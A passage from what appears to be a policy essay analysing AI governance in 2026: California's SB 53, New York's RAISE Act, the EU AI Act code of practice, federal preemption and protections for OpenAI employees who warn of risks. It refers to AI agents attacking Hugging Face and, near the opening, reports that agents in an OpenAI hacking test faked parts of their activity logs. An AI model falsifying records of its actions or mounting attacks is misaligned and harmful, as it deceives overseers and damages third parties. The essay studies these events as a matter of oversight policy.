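
It is less clear whether the fourth kind of incident occurred. KQED reports that the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion seems narrower. OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, and the agents also faked parts of their activity logs, which looks like deception the test was not meant to elicit. A stricter official could have argued that this counted as an incident, but the state would still have had to show that the deception materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

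Even a reported incident can stay secret, because the reports are exempt from California's public records law and the state will publish only anonymized totals, starting in January 2027. Large developers must also send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, but these are confidential too.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". No penalty under the law has become public. Xinhua reported that California's November lawsuit against OpenAI relied on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws instead of SB 53. This is perhaps because those laws let a court order changes to a company's practices, while SB 53 provides only for fines when a developer breaks its safety rules.

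SB 1047, an earlier bill by the same author, State Senator Scott Wiener, would have gone further by requiring yearly outside audits and a way to shut a model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. OpenAI's leaders opposed that bill but have called for a stronger SB 53 since the attack. Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the incident. It would at least have made outside audits compulsory, whereas in 2026 OpenAI could choose its investigators and limit what they examined. The investigators agreed to look at only 18 days of activity and not to assess how well the company had responded.

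In September 2026 Newsom signed two bills that partly revive the idea of audits. CIO Dive reports that SB 813 sets out how independent organizations can assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence. The standards should make audits more trustworthy, but the laws seem to regulate auditors more than they oblige developers to hire them.

### New York's RAISE Act

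New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amended version on March 27, 2026. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. The amendments brought it close to SB 53, with the same thresholds for computing power and revenue and nearly the same list of topics for the framework.

New York's law has stricter deadlines and fines than California's. A developer has 72 hours to report an incident, and the maximum penalty rises to $3 million after a first violation. But both states define an incident the same way, so a similar attack in 2027 might go unreported in either.

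The more important difference may be a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, funded by the large developers. Davis Polk notes that the department can write further rules, a task California's law mostly leaves to the legislature. Financial regulators also have long experience questioning companies about internal controls.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars a large developer from operating a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. The requirement resembles a license, but the statement mainly identifies the company, its owners and its contacts. A developer that doesn't file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year.

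The ownership rules also fit AI developers poorly. A private company must name everyone who owns at least 5% of it, but a publicly traded company must name only those who own at least 50%. Once Anthropic's shares are publicly traded, its statement might name neither the founders nor the trust that will control it, although the G20/OECD Principles call for disclosure of such arrangements. The new office can require additional information, so it could close this gap by asking about voting power as well as ownership.

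### The EU code gives each level a job

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2, 2025. Its strictest duties cover models that pose "systemic risk". The act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, poses such a risk. Developers can show that they comply by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

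The safety and security chapter asks companies to assign four responsibilities, which closely follow the three lines model.

| Responsibility | Who might hold it | Place in the three lines model |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A risk or audit committee of the board, or another independent body | The board |
| Ownership | The executives in charge of research or products | First line |
| Support and monitoring | A chief risk officer who does not run the activities that create the risk | Second line |
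| Assurance | The head of internal audit, with outside help where appropriate | Third line |

The code also asks companies to give these people enough staff, money and access to information. This is much more specific than SB 53's "internal governance practices". It also addresses the lack of internal audit that SaferAI's graders found at OpenAI and Anthropic.

Signatories must also decide whether a model's risk is acceptable before proceeding with it. They write the criteria themselves, so a board that had already accepted a 1% chance of disaster could still approve the release.

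The AI Act gives the final say within the EU to a body outside the company, the European Commission. If the Commission has serious concerns about a model, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market, and it can fine a developer that refuses. A withdrawal in Europe would not stop the developer from releasing the model in the United States or using it internally, but losing the European market would be expensive.

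| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | August 2, 2025; Commission can enforce from August 2, 2026 |
| Internal governance | Describe it | Describe it in detail | Assign four responsibilities |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
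| Can an outsider stop a release? | No | No | Yes, within the EU |

For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum European fine is $600 million. The Commission gained its enforcement powers only in August 2026, so it is too early to know how readily it will use them.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

The Trump administration and its allies in Congress have tried to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In September 2025 the Federal Communications Commission suggested it might use its authority to override state AI laws. Attorneys general from more than 20 states objected, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025).

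President Trump signed an executive order on December 11, 2025. DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) explains that the order directs federal agencies to challenge state laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome national standard". Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) warns that the Justice Department might challenge the RAISE Act.

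An executive order cannot repeal a state law. An agency would have to persuade a court that federal law already overrides it, which is difficult when there is so little federal law on AI. Mission Local reported that the United States still had no comprehensive AI statute as of September 2026. Congress is therefore the greater threat to both state laws. SB 53 provides that it does not apply where federal law preempts it.

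Both states would accept a federal system for reporting incidents if it were at least as strict as their own. Davis Polk notes that no such system exists.

### Why employees matter

Every law described so far depends on what the developer knows and admits, but employees usually learn of a danger first. An OpenAI team saw the agents' messages about two months before the attack on Hugging Face. At that point, directors, investors and state officials could have known about the messages only if someone inside the company told them.

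Employees are also hard to replace. OpenAI's staff reversed the board's dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023 by threatening to leave, and employees could use the same leverage to push for safety. That leverage may weaken as AI systems take over more of the research.

An employee who warns outsiders risks losing a job and a great deal of money. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticize the company. Those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, refused to sign, though he said the equity at stake made up about 85% of his family's net worth. Altman said that he was embarrassed and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's equity. The company then released former employees from the agreements.

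The threat could deter former employees from speaking even if OpenAI never carried it out. For someone with $2 million in shares who saw a 10% chance of losing them, speaking would mean an expected loss of $200,000. If that person stayed silent, the public would never learn what they had withheld.

### The right to warn

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI developers, 11 of them from OpenAI, published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate because these laws protect people who report illegal acts, while many dangers of AI involve no illegal act. The whistleblowing provisions of the G20/OECD Principles have nearly the same weakness.

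SB 53 fixes this for some employees. It protects those who have reasonable cause to believe that their employer's activities pose "a specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the employer has broken no law. It only partly meets the letter's other requests.

| What the 2024 letter asked for | What SB 53 provides |
|---|---|
| No agreements that forbid criticism over risks | No contract may stop a protected employee from reporting to managers or the authorities, but contracts may still restrict public criticism |
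| An anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent expert organization | An anonymous internal channel at large developers and a state hotline, but no independent organization |
| A culture in which staff can discuss risks in public | Nothing |
| No retaliation against staff who go public after other channels fail | Nothing |

The internal reporting channel may be the law's most useful change to corporate governance. A large developer must send monthly updates to each person who reports a danger through it, and must share the reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. If a report accuses a director or officer, the company need not share it with that person. Directors therefore receive some warnings that managers would have preferred to withhold, and they cannot easily claim later that they were not told.

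Sharing reports with the board only once a quarter is slow, though. If one of OpenAI's staff had reported the suspicious activity they noticed on June 27, 2026, the company could have waited until late September to show the board the report, more than two months after the attack.

SB 53 protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who noticed strange behavior while working on a product might not qualify. California's general whistleblower statute would still protect that engineer for reporting a suspected breach of law, including SB 53, but not for reporting a danger that breaks no law.

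New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower protection. EU whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2, 2026. In some circumstances they protect people who go public, which SB 53 never does, but they cover only reports of a suspected breach.

### Two campaigns by employees in 2026

On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, puts the number of OpenAI employees among them at 394, or about a third.

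The employees addressed the government because a single developer that slows down may fall behind its competitors. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk backed the call. The letter may have made this easier by showing executives that many of their own staff agreed. But the attack had also changed the debate, so it is hard to know how much the letter contributed.

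OpenAI's staff also pressed their president, Greg Brockman, over political donations. He and his wife had promised $50 million to Leading the Future, a political action committee that campaigns against candidates who favor stricter AI regulation, according to *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026). Brockman told staff that he had no plans to give the second $25 million and called the matter "so much of a distraction" (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026), which drew on internal Slack messages, credited the employees with his decision.

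Public criticism was also intense, so the staff may not deserve all the credit. The reversal came about a month before the midterm elections, after the committee had spent tens of millions of dollars. It also required little of OpenAI, because the money was Brockman's own and the company did not have to delay a model or give up revenue. Still, the employees influenced a senior executive on a subject over which they had no formal power.

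### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

By October 9, 2026, OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases.

OpenAI accused the three safety researchers it fired of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found they broke policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026). After the three responded publicly, OpenAI defended its decision in an internal memo and a public statement, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

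The researchers gave their own account in a letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) and two advisory groups:

- **Korbak** was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator investigating the attack. He said he had tried to follow company policies while OpenAI was still writing them. He told the Associated Press that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job.
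- **Balesni** was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems' reasoning readable, so that people can monitor it. He said board members and senior executives knew about this work, and that he removed sensitive details before sharing documents.
- **Wang** had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She said the IT department failed to remove the access when she asked, and that she reported it within minutes when she opened a sensitive message by accident.

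All three denied leaking information to the press for an article about new AI designs that would be harder to monitor. They also said OpenAI had never asked them about a rumor involving a memo to the board.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI has not published its investigation. A company can have good reasons to dismiss people who mishandle secrets, even if they work on safety. But if the rules were changing during the investigation, OpenAI could have warned the researchers before dismissing them. The SSC is well placed to find out what happened, because two of its members, Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, do not sit on the board of the business that dismissed the researchers.

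Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they could discourage other employees. Korbak and colleagues wrote that "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is" and asked the company to set clear rules for working with outside safety organizations. They also urged it to keep its promise to give outside evaluators access similar to employees'. OpenAI followed through on part of this in November, when it announced that METR and three other organizations would work inside the company.

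### Would the law protect them?

Korbak, Wang and Balesni do not claim in their letter that OpenAI broke a whistleblower law. If they sued under SB 53, they would probably qualify as protected employees, since their jobs involved assessing serious risks. But the law protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities, managers and colleagues with authority to investigate, and does not mention outside evaluators. Korbak's messages to METR would therefore probably not be protected, even if they described a catastrophic risk.

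Balesni's conversations with executives might count, but he would have to show that he was reporting a specific and substantial danger. OpenAI could reply that the loss of readable reasoning is a general industry concern. Wang's account is about email access and doesn't describe any warning for which the company might have punished an employee.

If any of them could show that a protected report contributed to the dismissal, the law would require OpenAI to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. A court could also grant temporary relief early in the case, and would have to consider the chilling effect on other employees when deciding whether to grant it.

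California could fix the main gap by adding qualified outside evaluators to the list of people who may receive a protected report. It could start with the registry of auditors it created in September. The state would also need rules to protect trade secrets and dangerous technical details, because an evaluator is not a public authority.

### Amodei's proposal and the charge of regulatory capture

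In November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei outlined a law for frontier developers that would go well beyond SB 53. It would include:

- mandatory risk assessments and outside testing
- evaluators working inside the companies
- government power to block risky training
- a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer uses a much stronger model to help build the next one

Amodei opposes a general pause, but his plan would let a government intervene earlier than the Commission can with its power to withdraw a model from the European market. In the example, a government could block the training run before the company had a $10 billion model to release. Evaluators inside the company could also tell officials whether the managers' estimate of the risk was honest. OpenAI's arrangement with its evaluators is voluntary, but a law could prevent a company from removing evaluators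 after an unwelcome report.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The charge is that established companies want rules that keep competitors out. It has some merit, because safety rules have fixed costs. If compliance cost $50 million a year, that would be 0.1% of revenue for a developer earning $50 billion and 10% for one earning $500 million. Large developers would also have the most influence over what counts as an adequate test.

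A revenue threshold like SB 53's would exempt most small companies, even those with dangerous models. The effect of the waiting period would depend on how Congress wrote it. If every developer had to wait after each major advance, the leader would keep its lead. If the wait applied only to models much stronger than anything already in use, a competitor two months behind could catch up while the leader waited. A company trying to entrench itself would prefer the universal wait, so Anthropic could answer part of the charge by supporting the narrower one.
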